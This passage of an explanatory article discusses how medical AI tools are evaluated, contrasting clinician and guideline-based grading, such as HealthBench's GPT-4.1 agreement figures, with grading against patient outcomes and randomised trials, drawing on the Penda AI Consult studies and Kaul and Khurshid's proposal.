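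A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped find an infant's heart defect, and that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The trial neither supports nor contradicts this account. A tool that finds one such defect in several thousand visits could be well worth having without visibly changing the failure rate, and the benefit to the child could come years after the 14-day follow-up ended. But nobody can know what the officer would have done without the tool, and a few memorable cases don't show how often it distracts officers from something else.

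### How most medical AI is graded

Most tests of medical AI don't follow patients at all. Kaul and Khurshid started from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 involved treatment planning or recommendations. They sorted these by the source of the reference labels:

| Source of the correct answer | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Opinions of clinicians or other experts | 399 |
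| Clinical guidelines | 303 |
| Outcomes in patient records | 47 |
| Outcomes in randomised trials | 4 |
| Drug labels | 4 |
| Other or unclear | 32 |

Opinions and guidelines account for 702 of the 789 studies, or 89%. Kaul and Khurshid had a language model classify the studies from their titles and abstracts and then checked its work by hand. A few studies may still be in the wrong row, but such errors are very unlikely to change the overall pattern. Among the 180 treatment-focused tests that other researchers could reuse, 16 used outcomes from records and none used outcomes from randomised trials.

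Many tests don't cover treatment. Kaul and Khurshid examined 1,277 questions from a well-known series of case puzzles in the medical journal *JAMA*. More than half asked for a diagnosis, and only about 18% involved assessing or changing a treatment. Even a randomised trial can be run without patients. In one trial described in the internal medicine review, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and their median score was 76% with a language model and 74% without.

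Kaul and Khurshid use real cases to show how written authorities can produce a wrong reference answer. In one case, a 28-year-old woman had been in hospital nine times in a year with pancreatitis, an inflamed pancreas. Her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the attacks stopped. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question and asked Google's Gemini to check the answers against the drug's official label, as the makers of one benchmark had done. Gemini accepted "ineffective" as correct. The label covers only approved uses, which don't include pancreatitis. When Kaul and Khurshid added the published case report, Gemini chose "effective, with low certainty".

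In another case, an 87-year-old woman had swollen ankles, a side effect of her heart drug diltiazem. She was also taking furosemide, which removes fluid but had worsened her low potassium. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites guidelines, instead recommended more furosemide. A grader who checked only whether answers agreed with heart failure guidelines might have preferred the AI's answer.

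These cases show that guidelines can miss something important about a patient. They are weak evidence about which treatment is best, because each patient received only one plan and some patients improve for reasons unrelated to the plan. Kaul and Khurshid's stronger argument is about what a tester can learn from agreement alone.

### Agreement on 5,105 items

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests AI models on health questions. Clinicians write criteria for a good answer, and another model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each answer meets them. OpenAI compared these decisions with clinicians' own and reported that GPT-4.1 had reached "clinician-level agreement".

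For 5,105 items, the criterion was that the answer contained no factual errors. GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged each one:

| Clinicians' verdicts | GPT-4.1 found no error | GPT-4.1 found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Both found no error | 3,175 | 221 |
| Split | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both found an error | 246 | 205 |

The two clinicians agreed with each other on 3,847 of the 5,105 items, or 75.4%. GPT-4.1 agreed with both of them on 3,380 items, and with one of them on the 1,258 items on which they disagreed. Counting each of those 1,258 items as half an agreement, its average agreement with a single clinician was 78.5%. By this simple count, it agreed with the clinicians slightly more than they agreed with each other.

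No measure of agreement calculated from this table can show whether GPT-4.1 or the clinicians were more accurate. Suppose that all three judges were right whenever they agreed. The table would then be the same whether GPT-4.1 was right or wrong on the other 1,725 items, where at least one clinician disagreed with it. If it was wrong on all of them, its accuracy was 3,380 / 5,105, or 66.2%, and the clinicians' average was about 88%. If it was right on all of them, its accuracy was 100% and the clinicians' average was 78.5%.

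Neither extreme is likely. Trusting the two clinicians whenever they agree narrows the range: GPT-4.1 then made at least 467 mistakes, so its accuracy was at most 91%. But this assumes that the two clinicians never make the same mistake. Even the lower limit of 66.2% assumes that GPT-4.1 and both clinicians are never wrong together. Such shared errors matter most if all three learned from the same outdated source.

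Experts may also leave out some of their experience when they write test criteria. In HealthBench Professional, a later version for medical professionals, Kaul and Khurshid found that a guideline or similar document directly supported about 86% of the clinical criteria. Large studies of medical practice find that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that doctors rely on official texts when grading but treat real patients more flexibly. This may be partly true, but doctors also depart from guidelines because they forget them or their knowledge is out of date, and then the written criteria could be better than the practice.

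### What clinicians' judgement can do

Clinicians can judge an AI's answer before anyone acts on it. A language model that recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug should fail their review, without any need for data on deaths. In 2024 Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version of AI Consult. The team could assess 99 and found no unsafe advice. That result is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, so the review was a check for common dangers and could not guarantee that the advice was always safe. In the 2025 trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 to some degree unsafe or inappropriate.

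Expert reviewers also catch errors that follow-up calls would miss. During the first Penda study, AI Consult gave no warning when an officer prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The patient might feel well eight days later, but a doctor reading the record can recognise the risk because it is known from earlier patients' outcomes. When good evidence supports an expert's opinion, expert review is an inexpensive way to apply what medicine has learned from outcomes.

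People have to judge whether a message about a terminal illness is kind, or whether a plan respects a patient's wishes, because no separate outcome could prove their judgement wrong. Patients can often judge these things better than clinicians, because the message is about them and the wishes are theirs. Kaul and Khurshid would keep human judges for empathy, social norms and ethics.

### Objections to relying on outcomes

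Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train medical AI on long-term patient records and test it on randomised trials. These tests need not put patients at risk, because a tester can describe a completed trial, ask the model which treatment did better, and compare its answer with the result. The tester has to choose trials that were not in the model's training data, because a model that has read the published result could repeat it.

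They also answer objections to their proposal. One is that training on patient records violates privacy. They reply that medical models already use sensitive records, and that developers can learn the effects of treatments from groups while protecting individuals. They concede that records are often fragmented and hard to obtain, that most databases aren't ready for large-scale training, and that most of the available material is text. They therefore propose a gradual change over several years. Confounding would remain a problem even with complete records.

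Besides the problems of size and lost patients, randomised trials can exclude the kinds of people doctors usually treat, and they measure average effects that may not apply to an individual. Kaul and Khurshid respond that a model can learn how a trial's design biases its result and correct for it. That would help only if the correction were right, which testers would have to check against better trials.

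Hospitals may also insist that AI follow guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid want AI to help improve the guidelines, which often rest on uncertain or disputed evidence. Both aims are compatible if a system follows current guidelines with patients while researchers separately test its recommendations that differ from them.

The last objection is that focusing on treatment would devalue diagnosis, note-taking and other intermediate tasks, where medical AI has been most successful. Kaul and Khurshid reply that these tasks serve treatment and would benefit from a model that takes treatment into account. For instance, a program that writes up consultations could prompt the doctor for information that the likely treatment requires. They ask only that developers estimate how much success at such a task helps patients, though a program that saves doctors an hour of typing is useful even if no patient lives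 longer.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides want clinicians to stop dangerous advice before it reaches patients. They disagree about whether a better grade from clinicians is evidence that patients will do better. Agweyu and colleagues think that better diagnoses and treatment plans may eventually improve patients' health, if current theories about how care improves are right. Kaul and Khurshid think that agreement with clinicians has no fixed relationship with the truth. They consider a clinician's grade another surrogate endpoint, which researchers have to show predicts patients' outcomes.

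The Penda studies could not show this. Experts graded 2,000 visits in the trial, and at a failure rate of 2%, about 40 of those patients would have had a treatment failure. If the half of visits with good grades had 16 failures and the half with poor grades had 24, the first half would have had one-third fewer, but chance alone often produces a gap of eight between numbers this small.

The dispute matters most when the AI and the clinician disagree. In the trial, officers fully followed the red alerts in only about a fifth of the cases reviewed. The panel thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. The panel may have been right, but it had only the records, while the officers had seen the patients.

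Researchers could use Penda's software to test such disagreements. In the first study, it also ran silently for officers without the tool and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Researchers could show a random selection of red alerts, hide the rest, and compare the outcomes of the two groups of patients. Hiding an alert would be ethical only if experts disagreed about its advice, so clinicians would still have to exclude the clearly dangerous cases first.
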